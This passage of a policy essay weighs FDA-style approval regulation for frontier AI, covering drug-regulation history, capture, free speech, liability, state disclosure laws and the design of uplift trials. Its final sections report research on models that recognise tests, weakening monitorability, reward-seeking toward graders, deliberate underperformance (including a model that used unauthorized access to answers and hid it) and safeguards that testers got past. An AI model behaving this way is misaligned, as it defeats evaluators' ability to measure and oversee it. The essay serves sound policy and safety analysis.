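Carpenter and Ezell see two obstacles as the greatest. The first is enforcing rigorous testing and limits on what developers may build and release. The second, which they think is perhaps the most important, is that AI has no established indicators of catastrophic risk, whereas drug approval depends on large samples and well-defined risks.

They then argue against giving up on approval regulation. American drug regulation also began without a general veto. The 1906 food and drug law let the government inspect medicines and remove them from the market, and only vaccines and similar products needed something like prior approval, from 1902. The general veto and the effectiveness requirement came decades later, as pharmacology, statistics and clinical trial design developed alongside the rules. Regulation also influenced the science. For example, the FDA's experience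 contributed to the use of surrogate endpoints.

On this view, lighter rules for AI are worth having partly because regulators can learn from them. Carpenter suggests starting with a register of models and measuring how much useful evidence it produces, how much each extra question costs developers, and how often developers build models without registering them. The number of unregistered models that officials discover would at least give them a minimum for the total. He also thinks AI rules may be easier to reverse than rules in other fields, so a bad experiment would do less harm.

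Countries can also learn from each other. European drug regulators long accepted weaker evidence than the FDA did. They later moved towards the American standard, whereas a race to the bottom would have lowered it. Many observers now consider the European standard stricter.

The elixir and thalidomide disasters, which led to the laws of 1938 and 1962, were terrible, but the country survived them and could change its rules before the next drug came along. Carpenter and Ezell briefly acknowledge that the worst harms from AI might create conditions that are hard to escape, and that this possibility may call for stricter rules from the start. They don't settle whether it does, though they warn against using an imagined end of the world to justify the most restrictive rule available.

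Carpenter's later paper with Ezell and colleagues, *Dark Speculation* (2025), proposes a way to learn about catastrophes before they happen. One group would write detailed stories of catastrophes that haven't happened, and insurance experts, working independently, would estimate how likely and how costly each would be. The aim is to identify and study dangers that nobody has yet imagined. The paper takes no position on what regulation should follow and repeats the earlier doubts about approval.

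The US Treasury already does something similar for terrorism. Each year it describes a hypothetical attack and requires all but the smallest relevant insurers to estimate their losses. In the 2026 scenario, a hijacked cargo plane crashed into data centres in Virginia and a cyberattack hit a cloud provider. In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) call for a version for AI and note that the whole terrorism programme costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year. They concede that AI catastrophes could be much larger than any of these scenarios and that one catastrophe could set off others.

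At that price the exercise seems well worth trying, and it could show which harms to test for first. But it wouldn't remove the larger of Carpenter and Ezell's two obstacles. An insurer can estimate the cost of a week-long cloud outage, but a regulator deciding whether to approve a model needs to know how much that model raises the chance of one.

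## The case against a government gate

Some critics would reject a release veto even if a regulator could define the product and measure its risks. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson made this case in the R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"* (2023). They made it again in *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* (2026), after Kevin Hassett, a senior economic adviser to President Trump, said the administration was considering an FDA-like rule for advanced models. The more cautious *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, written by Guha, Lawrence and colleagues in late 2023, warns against rushing into heavy regulation but doesn't rule it out.

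Critics argue that officials would delay useful models, that approval would favour the largest developers, and that requiring a licence to release a model may restrict speech. They also think that courts, insurers and disclosure laws could provide much of the protection that approval is meant to provide.

### Blame and delay

If the FDA approves a drug that kills a child, reporters interview the parents and Congress holds hearings. If a child dies of a disease that an unapproved drug would have cured, the parents may never learn that the drug existed. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* argues that reviewers therefore care much more about avoiding Type I errors (approving a bad drug) than Type II errors (rejecting or delaying a good one). It adds that bad approvals tend to get corrected because doctors notice when patients fall ill, while nobody notices that a good drug is missing.

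Henry Miller, who led the FDA team that reviewed genetically engineered insulin in the early 1980s, says his team was ready to recommend approval after four months, at a time when the average review took more than two and a half years. His supervisor agreed that the evidence was compelling but refused to sign, because a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong.

This is one official's recollection, but *Protection without Capture* (Carpenter 2004) gives a theoretical reason to expect such behaviour. In its model, a regulator wants to protect its reputation for safety, and recalling a bad drug doesn't restore that reputation. So the regulator keeps reviewing even after a drug's estimated danger falls below the benefit of approving it, since further evidence might still reveal a mistake.

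In the same model, the bias weakens when patients organize. Delay then hurts the regulator, so it approves drugs faster. More than 1,000 people protested outside the FDA in 1988 to demand access to experimental AIDS treatments, and the agency later approved the AIDS drug ddI quickly. AI developers and their customers would probably complain loudly about a delayed model, but people who might benefit from a medical discovery made with it wouldn't know to complain.

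Thierer and Chilson point out that a drug takes 10 to 15 years to go from discovery to registration, while AI models often last only 10 to 15 months. The comparison overstates the regulator's share of the time, because research and trials take up most of those years. But even the FDA's standard ten-month review would use up most of such a model's useful life.

In 1992, Congress responded to complaints about delay with a law that introduced application fees and set review deadlines of 12 months for standard drugs and six for priority ones. It cut the standard deadline to ten months in 1997. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

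### What happened just before the deadlines

In a 2008 study, Daniel Carpenter, Jerry Avorn and Evan James Zucker examined whether the deadlines had made drugs less safe. The study, which Harvard Magazine describes in *Prescription for Error?*, covered every new type of drug the FDA reviewed between 1950 and 2004. The researchers compared the timing of approvals before and after the 1992 law, then checked which drugs later had safety problems.

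After the law, a drug was 3.4 times as likely to win approval in the two months before its deadline as at other times in the review, and 2.7 times as likely as in the two months afterwards. The earlier four decades showed no such cluster. Compared with drugs approved at other times, those in the cluster were:

- three times as likely to leave the market for safety reasons
- twice as likely to have the maker discontinue at least one dosage form
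- two to seven times as likely to receive a "black box" warning, the FDA's most severe.

According to the trade magazine MM+M, the FDA had approved 97 drugs in the two-month window since 1993, and 14% of them later had serious safety problems, compared with 3% of 216 other drugs. That works out to about 14 drugs in the window and six or seven among the others. At the 3% rate, about three of the 97 drugs would have had problems, so the finding rests on roughly 11 extra drugs.

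Difficult applications might take longer and also involve riskier drugs. The researchers looked for signs of this, but drugs in the cluster were no more likely to be the first of their kind, to have gone to an outside advisory committee, or to treat conditions that often put people in hospital. Reviewers may still have had doubts that these measures don't capture. But the comparison group included drugs approved after their deadlines, which should have been the most difficult.

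The FDA's drug chief, Janet Woodcock, replied that the agency wouldn't approve a drug if it wasn't ready. CTV News' *FDA deadlines may impact drug safety* reported that the researchers rechecked their statistics and stood by them. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) again found that decisions piled up before deadlines and linked the deadlines to later safety problems. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli disputed that analysis in *Time Enough for Safety*, so the link to safety problems is less certain than the finding that decisions pile up before deadlines.

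Critics of the FDA have a further reply in *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, which notes that more drugs left the market after the reforms of the 1990s only because the agency had approved more, and that the rate of withdrawals didn't rise. Both findings can be true, because more reviewers can speed up decisions safely while a fixed deadline makes some of those decisions worse. This explanation fits Carpenter and Ting's earlier result that shorter expected reviews went with fewer apparent errors. Carpenter himself recommended paying for more staff.

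An AI regulator could therefore make both mistakes. Without a deadline, it would be tempted to wait, and with one, it might approve models its staff hadn't finished examining. The claim that bad approvals correct themselves is also wrong for open-weight models, because nobody can recall those models after release.

### Who benefits from approval

Lyons (2026) argues in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* that established developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic can afford compliance much more easily than start-ups. He says this is why economists were less surprised than most when Sam Altman asked the Senate for licensing in 2023. Guha and colleagues cite a study that put the median cost of bringing a new drug to market at $985 million and warn that heavy requirements could leave AI in the hands of a few large companies.

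Thierer and Chilson make the stronger claim that a regulator dedicated to AI would face a high risk of capture, meaning it would come to serve the industry instead of the public. The largest developers would help write the rules, and neither they nor the agency would want disruption from newcomers. Some supporters of regulation share the concern. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) says President Trump is wrong to oppose regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

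The economist George Stigler gave capture theory its best-known form in 1971. He advised researchers to infer a regulation's real purpose from who gains by it. Large drug companies seem to gain from the FDA. A study of drugs approved between 1990 and 1992 found that companies with more employees, research spending and past applications got faster approval.

Carpenter shows that this evidence doesn't prove capture. He imagines firms with equal political influence and equally good products, and a regulator that cares only about its reputation and patients' demands. Large, old firms would still get faster approvals.

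One reason is familiarity. Part of a product's danger comes from the product itself and part from the firm, such as how carefully it manufactures. Suppose the regulator's uncertainty about each part, measured as a variance, starts at 1. For a newcomer's product, the total is 2. Each approved product teaches the regulator more about the firm. In Carpenter's model, nine approved products reduce the uncertainty about the firm to

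1 / (1 + 9) = 0.1,

which brings the total for its tenth product down to 1.1. If each year of review adds 1 to the inverse of the variance, reaching an uncertainty of 0.5 takes 1.5 years for the newcomer but only 1.1 for the familiar firm.

A regulator may approve a familiar firm's product faster than an unknown firm's identical product with identical test results, even if the familiar firm's past products have been somewhat more dangerous than average. This can happen when the evidence is good enough for an early decision.

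Early entrants also benefit, because patients who already have a treatment put less pressure on the regulator to approve another. If the first drug for a disease cures half of all patients, an equally good second drug can help only half of those who remain, or a quarter of the total. Leaving aside drugs still in development, the second drug would have to cure all the remaining patients to create as much political demand as the first. Large firms usually enter new markets sooner, so they gain most from this.

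Researchers can test Carpenter's account against capture theory. If he is right, large firms' apparent advantage should shrink or vanish once researchers account for how many products each firm has submitted before. The advantage of entering early should depend on how well patients have organized, whereas under capture theory it would depend on the producers' political strength. Carpenter allows that capture can happen, and in his model political influence increases the early entrant's advantage.

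Keeping lobbyists away from an AI regulator therefore wouldn't make approval neutral. A developer on its tenth application would probably get a faster decision than a start-up with an equally safe model, and the start-up might run out of money while it waited. The first laboratory to offer a valuable new ability could also get a quicker review than a later one with a safer version. The experienced developer's advantage would be smaller if training methods changed so fast that the regulator could learn little about its next model from its old ones.

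The critics therefore have good reason to predict that approval would help large developers, but this wouldn't show that the developers controlled the regulator. Some remedies also follow from the model. Guha and colleagues discuss "regulatory sandboxes", in which companies test new products under supervision before release. A newcomer could use one to build a record with the regulator. Requiring approval only above a high threshold would exempt most small developers, though not one that trained a frontier model.

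### Free speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to restrict speech. Courts are especially hostile to "prior restraints", which forbid expression before it takes place. Thierer and Chilson argue that requiring approval for tools that generate speech, as the government does for drugs, sounds a lot like an unconstitutional prior restraint.

In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) expect approval regulation to survive a legal challenge. They work at organizations concerned with AI risk and favour restricting dangerous models, but they set out the opposing arguments in detail. The Supreme Court has not settled whether software or a language model's output is speech, so they consider the parts of a model separately.

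- **Training algorithms** probably count as speech, because engineers write them and discuss them with each other. In the 1990s, Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required a licence to export his encryption program, and a district court agreed that his source code was speech. The case isn't binding precedent.
- **Weights** probably don't count. They are numbers that instruct a machine, and people don't exchange ideas by discussing them one at a time. Opponents answer that a language model exists to produce expression, so nobody can separate its working parts from its expressive ones.
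- **Outputs** probably count as the speech of the person using the model. Courts also protect the right to receive information, even from foreign propagandists, so users might object to losing access to a model.

If the First Amendment does apply, the outcome depends partly on the type of restraint. To stop the publication of particular information, the government has to show that publishing it would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. The government failed to meet that test in 1971, when it tried to stop the *New York Times* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In 1979 a district court did block a magazine article on how to build a hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published related material.

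Courts treat licensing schemes less harshly if they include four safeguards: clear standards, prompt decisions, judicial review, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. Each could be a problem for an FDA-style veto. Regulators have no agreed measures of catastrophic AI risk on which to base clear standards, and requiring prompt decisions raises the problem of deadlines again. Making the government justify a refusal conflicts with the main argument for licensing, that developers should have to prove their models safe. The safeguards aren't necessary if a court finds that the scheme ignores content and regulates only the time, place or manner of speech.

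The legal standard may therefore depend on what the safety tests examine. A court might see a test of whether a model breaks into computer networks as a check on conduct, in which case the rule would have to serve an important public interest and be substantially related to it. A test of whether the model explains how to make a pathogen examines what the model writes, so a court might require a compelling interest and a narrowly drawn rule. Mark and Scher think the government could meet even this stricter standard for biological weapons. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training terrorist groups in peaceful conflict resolution without requiring proof that an attack was imminent. Mark and Scher are less sure that judges would accept the more abstract danger of losing control of an AI system.

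The free-speech objection seriously limits how Congress could write a veto, but it probably doesn't rule one out. A veto limited to listed abilities, with quick appeals, would be much easier to defend than a power to refuse any model that hadn't been "proven safe". Londono (2026) also worries about vague powers, arguing in *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* that officials face few clear limits when they punish AI companies. Mark and Scher expect administrative law to be the larger obstacle, because an agency would need new authority from Congress and its procedures might be too slow for AI.

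### Regulating something else

Guha and colleagues argue that a licence for AI may target the wrong thing. They cite a widely reported 2023 study in which students used chatbots for an hour to learn how someone might cause a pandemic. Guha and colleagues found that Wikipedia gave substantially similar pointers. Someone who wants to make a pathogen also needs materials and a laboratory, so controls on those would apply whether the instructions came from a chatbot or a library.

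The result comes from comparing Wikipedia with the chatbots of 2023, so it is weak evidence of what current models add. Controls on laboratories are worth having in any case, but they can't help against a hacker, who may need only a computer.

Thierer and Chilson would leave AI to the agencies that already regulate its uses, such as those responsible for cars and medical devices. They argue that a single AI agency would have to understand every industry. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) disagree in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*. They want Congress to create a new expert agency, and they compare relying on laws written for other purposes and industries to piling up quick fixes in software until it hardly works.

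In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) prefers independent bodies that set standards and audit developers, partly because the White House could control a regulator. Someone would also have to oversee the auditors. Guha and colleagues warn that auditors may not be independent of the companies they check.

### Liability and insurance

Lyons puts more trust in companies and courts. In April 2026, Anthropic found that its Mythos model could discover and exploit security flaws across the digital economy. Although no law required it to, the company held back public release and gave access to a small group of companies, including Amazon and Google, to improve their defences. Lyons expects lawsuits to strengthen the incentives for such caution and to reveal, case by case, which design choices injure people.

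Lawsuits can expose internal documents and test results that a developer would never publish, but usually only after someone has been hurt. A developer also has little reason to fear damages larger than its assets, which is one of the main arguments for a gate in the economic models.

Insurance could restore some of the incentive. Suppose an AI developer worth $1 billion has a 1% chance each year of causing $10 billion in damage, and that safeguards costing $20 million a year would halve the chance. Without insurance, the developer can lose only $1 billion, so the safeguards would save it an average of $5 million a year and it wouldn't buy them. With full insurance at a fair price, the safeguards would cut its annual premium from $100 million to $50 million, and it would buy them.

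This works only if the insurer can tell whether the safeguards exist and how well they work. Otherwise the premium is the same with or without them, and the developer, now protected from the loss, has even less reason to be careful, a problem economists call moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) finds that insurance reduces harm overall only when the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh moral hazard. Insurers can prevent losses by inspecting a company, setting conditions for cover or paying for safety research.

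Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, doesn't expect a suitable insurance market to form by itself. He proposes that governments require frontier developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a specialized insurer that the developers own jointly. His plan would bar a developer from insuring itself through a subsidiary.

If developers couldn't legally release a model without insurance, an insurer that refused cover would in effect have a veto. It would also need much the same evidence as a regulator, though it might keep that evidence confidential.

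### What the state laws make developers disclose

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, rests on the idea that governments need better evidence before they choose stricter rules. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, describes an approach in which developers design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies get powers to check developers' claims. The report also says that California needs stronger evaluation capacity and must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

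New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow a similar approach and take effect at the start of 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) describes the reporting deadlines and fines, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (the law firm Morrison Foerster, July 2026) covers the audits.

| Tool | What developers must reveal | What it lacks without a veto |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | Documents and test results that a court orders them to produce, usually after an injury | Any check before release |
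| Insurance | Whatever the insurer requires before offering cover | Any hold over a developer that can release without cover |
| California's SB 53 | Safety frameworks, reports on new models, and serious incidents within 15 days | Power to stop a release when a report is alarming |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar information, with serious incidents reported within 72 hours | The same power, and a first fine is at most $1 million |
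| Illinois's SB 315 | Similar information, plus an independent audit each year from 2028 | Power to stop a release after a bad audit |

New York's law applies to large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the maximum first fine is under 0.2% of annual revenue for every company the law covers. A fine that small may be enough to make a developer file a report, since filing costs little, but it gives the developer almost no reason to withhold a profitable model.

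Disclosure also doesn't screen out bad products the way a veto does, since a developer can release a model with poor results as long as it reports them. Buyers may then choose another model, but a criminal looking for a hacking tool might find those results attractive.

The laws still produce records that a future regulator would need of how often incidents happen and whether developers' own tests predicted them. Collecting these records doesn't delay any model, which answers the critics' first objection. But if Anthropic had released Mythos to everyone, SB 53 would have required a report on the model and given California no power to stop the release.

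## Whether AI evaluations can do the work of clinical trials

A regulator with the power to stop a release would still need evidence to decide when to use that power. Drug agencies get most of their evidence from pivotal trials, the large late-stage experiments on which they base approvals. Before a pivotal trial begins, statisticians calculate how many patients it needs. The sponsor also names the outcome it will measure, usually one that matters to patients, and registers the plan so that nobody can change the outcome after seeing the results. The trial randomly assigns patients to receive either the drug or a comparison, which may be a placebo or an older treatment. The drug acts the same way whether or not anyone is testing it.

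Since 2025, a few AI evaluations have had control groups, registered plans and graders who don't know which participants used a model. But a model, unlike a drug, may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

### Beginners in a biology laboratory

The most rigorous of these experiments is an uplift trial, like the one Salvador suggested for nerve agents. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether large language models (LLMs) help beginners with laboratory work like that needed to build a virus. They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but not AI tools. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block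 dangerous requests.

Both groups worked without guidance in a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The virus used in the exercise was harmless.

The researchers registered the trial before it began, and registered the statistical plan before they learned which participants had used models. An independent statistician made the random assignments. Two coordinators collected and shuffled the samples so that the staff judging them couldn't tell which group each sample came from. The participants did know their group, because a chatbot has no placebo equivalent.

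The main outcome was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with models either cutting a beginner's chance of success by three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

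Participants with models tended to do better on other measures. Of this group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. The group also did better on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers pooled all five tasks and estimated that models multiplied success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They hadn't planned that analysis in advance, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

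These numbers come from models that were already out of date. Developers launched four new frontier models while the trial was running, according to a co-author of the trial writing for METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models. The paper appeared in February 2026, half a year after the last session.

Newer models might have helped more. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found from chat records that the models had often given wrong advice in the DNA task, and they report that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. Participants in this task first had to choose the right pieces from a collection. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 model users who requested materials asked for the right ones but only 12 succeeded, which suggested that the main obstacle was a lack of hands-on skill. Rodriguez and colleagues checked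 the laboratory notebooks and found that many participants had requested extra pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used both the right pieces and the right method, so the success rate at the hands-on stage may have been 41%, not 21%.

It is unclear how much more help they would give a beginner. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), a test of how well models plan this kind of DNA work, found that the best model, GPT-6 Astra, produced an acceptable protocol only 27% of the time. An experienced biologist would catch most of its errors, but a beginner might not. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a September review, the evidence on laboratory uplift is mixed, and newer work shows that current models can accurately guide a user through recreating a live virus.

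### Why a small trial favours the developer

Hong and colleagues calculated their sample size in advance. They assumed that 18.8% of people would complete the core tasks without a model and 40.4% with one, and about 75 people per group would have been enough to detect a difference that large. The work was much harder than they or their outside forecasters expected. Because so few people finished, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

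A drug trial that is too small hurts the sponsor, because the default assumption is that the drug doesn't work and the trial usually fails to overturn it. In an uplift trial, the default assumption is that the model adds no danger, so a trial that is too small usually favors the developer. If a regulator treated "no significant difference" as a pass, a model that doubled the odds would pass this trial 64% of the time, and would pass a smaller, cheaper trial even more often. In the earlier example of a developer that stands to earn $2 billion from a release, a 64% chance of passing is worth $1.28 billion, so the trial's cost of $1.9 million would not deter the developer.

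Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) shows how this can happen. Before releasing Beam, the American developer ran a small trial in which novices planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus, some with Beam and some with Kimi K3, a Chinese model. The report acknowledges that the result wasn't statistically significant and that one outlier affected it, but concludes from the trial that neither model gives novices material help, which such a small sample can't support.

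Drug regulators can address this by requiring a sponsor to rule out harm above a stated size when they worry that a medicine is harmful. In 2008, for example, the FDA began asking makers of new diabetes drugs to show that the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for heart risk was below 1.8 times the risk in the comparison group. Under such a rule, a small trial puts the developer at a disadvantage because its wide confidence interval is more likely to extend past the limit.

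An AI regulator could set a limit of two, requiring developers to rule out a doubling of novices' success rate. The 2025 trial would have failed because its interval reached 2.62. If models made no difference and 6.6% of both groups finished, a trial would need roughly 900 people, about six times as many as the 2025 trial had, for an 80% chance of meeting the limit. Easier tasks, or a finer measure of progress than pass or fail, would reduce that number.

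### What other trials have measured

Other trials have replaced laboratory work with computer tasks. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, sometimes for up to 13 hours. With models, the novices were 4.16 times as accurate as with the internet alone and beat experts on three of the four problem sets that experts had also tried. Ten of the participants did all the written problems, so the result depends on fewer people than the total suggests. Most participants also reported little difficulty getting sensitive information out of the models despite the safeguards.

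The largest trial, reported in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), took place at Amazon before a model's release. Researchers had 527 people with limited training write plans for mock attacks using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) materials. Some had only the internet, some had the model from the start, and some wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with the model. Experts scored the plans without knowing which ones the model had influenced.

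The team had decided beforehand what would count as material uplift. An improvement had to be statistically significant and cover at least 10% of the scoring scale, both for people who started with the model and for those who revised with it. Requiring an effect in both comparisons makes false alarms less likely but real uplift easier to miss. Only the radiological plans met this standard. Amazon then trained the model further and strengthened its filters, and in a repeat test the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. The episode resembles approval regulation, except that the developer had helped to write the standard and decided for itself whether it had met it.

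Outside biology, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to make a piece of AI training software run faster. They were randomly assigned to work with Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with the newer model reached the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The software's running time is a finer measure than success or failure, so this kind of trial can provide more information per participant.

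| Trial | Who did what | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices, eight weeks of laboratory work | Internet without AI | 5.2% finished with models, 6.6% without |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices, biology problems on a computer | Internet without AI | 4.16 times as accurate with models |
| Gupta and colleagues | 527 people with limited training, written attack plans | Internet without the model | Material uplift in one of four fields |
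| METR | Eight hours of programming | An older model | 1.8 times as fast with the newer model |
| Reflection | A small group of novices, a written plan | A rival model | No significant difference |

What an evaluation measures depends on the comparison. Comparing a model's users with people who have the internet but no AI measures what AI adds in total, though that control group is getting harder to arrange now that search engines include AI answers. Comparing the model with a rival measures what one more release would add to what people can already get. This second comparison suits a decision about a single model, but danger can build up unnoticed if every developer uses it. Suppose each new model makes novices 1.2 times as successful as the one before, and regulators treat that increase as too small to matter. After five approvals, novices would be about 2.5 times as successful, even though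 no regulator had seen a worrying result.

### What a test score stands in for

Models of the same generation made novices four times as accurate on written tasks but had no detectable effect on whether novices finished the work in a laboratory. A regulator that saw only the written results would probably have thought the models more dangerous than the laboratory results suggest.

Drug companies can finish trials sooner by measuring a surrogate endpoint, such as tumour size, instead of waiting to see who survives. The surrogate is useful only if a change in it reliably predicts a change in the outcome, and sometimes it doesn't. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because patients with many irregular beats were more likely to die. But in a large trial of two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died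 within about ten months, compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo.

Failures on that scale are unusual, but drugs approved on the basis of surrogates are often never shown to benefit patients. In 2015, Chul Kim and Vinay Prasad examined 36 cancer approvals that the FDA had based on surrogates between 2008 and 2012. After a median of more than four years, later trials had shown longer survival for five of them and no improvement for 18. The effect on survival was still unknown for the other 13.

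AI evaluations need a longer chain of inference. If a developer measures how well a model answers questions about viruses, a regulator still has to infer how much the model would help a person, whether that person could carry out an attack, and how many people the attack would hurt. In the Amazon trial, even neighbouring steps were only loosely connected. Experts rated the model's instruction as expert-level or better in 69% of the chemical plans and 68% of the radiological ones, but only the radiological plans showed material uplift. Plan quality is itself a surrogate, because nobody carried out the plans.

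Medical researchers check a surrogate by collecting trials that measured both the surrogate and the final outcome. AI researchers can do this for the early steps between a test score and real harm, by comparing question-and-answer scores with laboratory results, but they will never have dozens of catastrophes to compare with test scores. There are fewer steps between test and harm for hacking than for biology, because a model that breaks into a realistic copy of a company's network has already done most of what a criminal would want from it.

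In the METR article, the laboratory trial's co-author proposes running large trials about twice a year to check what the quicker tests mean, while developers continue to use the quick tests for each release. This would work only for models that a developer can still restrict if a trial later reveals a problem, so it wouldn't help with open-weight releases. The main obstacle is time rather than money. The 2025 trial cost far less than the $30 million to $150 million that Prasad and Makary cite for a pivotal drug study, but it took four people more than a year, and a developer usually has days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. A regulator with a veto could make developers wait, but that would cause the delays that critics of approval fear.

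### Rare failures and the rule of three

Trials with human participants suit harms that a model would cause fairly often. For rarer failures, evaluators run the model many times and count how often it does something dangerous. Suppose each run has the same small chance p of a failure, and the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in N runs is then (1 − p)^N. The highest failure rate that a clean record leaves open, at 95% confidence, is the one at which this chance falls to 5%:

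(1 − p)^N = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives N × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/N.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives the limit of 0.1% for 3,000 clean tests in the earlier example of a model that changes every week. A widely used model might answer a billion requests in a short time, and a 0.1% failure rate would then mean a million failures. The true rate may be far lower, even zero, but 3,000 tests can't show that. To bring the limit down to one in a million, an evaluator would need three million clean tests. That is practical for short answers that software can grade, but much less so when each test is a day-long task that an expert has to review.

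Drug trials have the same statistical limit. A trial with 3,000 patients can't rule out a side effect that kills one in 1,000, and if a million people then take the drug, 1,000 could die. Agencies accept some of this uncertainty because a side effect usually harms only the person taking the drug, who might also benefit from it. But an AI model's failure can harm many people who never used it.

The rule also assumes that future use resembles the test, but people who want to misuse a model search for requests that work instead of sending typical ones. Suppose one in a million ways of wording a dangerous request gets past a model's safeguards. An evaluator who tries 3,000 wordings at random has a 0.3% chance of finding one. An attacker whose software tries a million has a 63% chance, and can then publish the successful wording for thousands of others to copy. The failures are no longer independent,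 and the average failure rate in the evaluator's sample hardly matters.

The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, published in December 2025, found that testers could get past the safeguards of every system they tried. The time they needed to find a general method had risen from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next. That is a real improvement, although a determined attacker can still spend several hours on the task. Hours of expert effort may be a more useful measure of a safeguard than a failure rate.

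Forecasting can make a small sample more informative. In 2025, Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic proposed measuring the probability, however small, that a model gives a dangerous answer to each test question, instead of recording only whether it gave one. The highest probabilities in a sample tend to rise in a regular way as the sample grows, so researchers can estimate how high they would be among many more questions. In their tests, the forecasts worked for up to about 1,000 times as many questions as in the original sample. With 3,000 questions to start from, the forecasts would cover up to about three million, far fewer than a billion. The method also assumes that later questions come from the same mix as the test questions, so it doesn't account for attackers who search for weak points.

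### Tests that the model can recognize

AI models increasingly notice when they may be under test and could behave better as a result, a problem regulators don't face when they measure a patient's liver in a clinical trial. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) examines frontier models before their release. Its article *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let people catch a model misbehaving are getting weaker. In the institute's tests, one recent model usually considered the possibility that it was in an evaluation. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) say in the technical report behind that article, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some of these properties are weakening faster than they expected.

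A model that considers this possibility won't necessarily act differently. But an evaluator who sees good behaviour can't easily tell whether the model would behave the same way with a real user.

Training can make the problem worse, because a model trained with automated graders may learn to pursue whatever they seem to reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run. When the model believed that its grader would reward one thing and its users or developers wanted another, later versions favored what the grader would reward more than earlier ones did. The finding shows that ordinary capability training can produce this tendency, but it doesn't show how the released o3 behaved, because the versions studied had not gone through safety training.

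A model that produces whatever graders will score highly gives the same answers as one that does what its developer intends when the grader, the developer and the user want the same thing, which they usually do. As Højmark and colleagues point out, high scores on tests of good behaviour can't distinguish the two. The difference would appear only when the model treated a situation as ungraded, or when the grader was wrong.

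Tests of ability can also miss what a model is able to do. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a law firm's summary of AISI research from December 2025, says that models could deliberately do badly when told to, but that the institute had no evidence of them doing so spontaneously. Højmark and colleagues describe a later case close to spontaneous underperformance, in which an Anthropic model that had gained unauthorized access to a test's answers handed in a deliberately imperfect solution because a perfect score might look suspicious.

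More often, the tester doesn't get the best out of the model. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the participants with models never uploaded a photograph for the model to analyse. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, models working alone often scored higher than the novices using them. Results also depend heavily on the number of attempts. GPT-6 Astra's success rate on the DNA protocols in *BenchBench-Cloning* was 27%, but with ten attempts at each of the 50 tasks, it solved 36 (72%) at least once. The higher figure is the right one if the user can recognize a good answer among the bad ones, as an expert often could. Novice trials may therefore be a poor guide to the danger from trained scientists, who are fewer but need less help.

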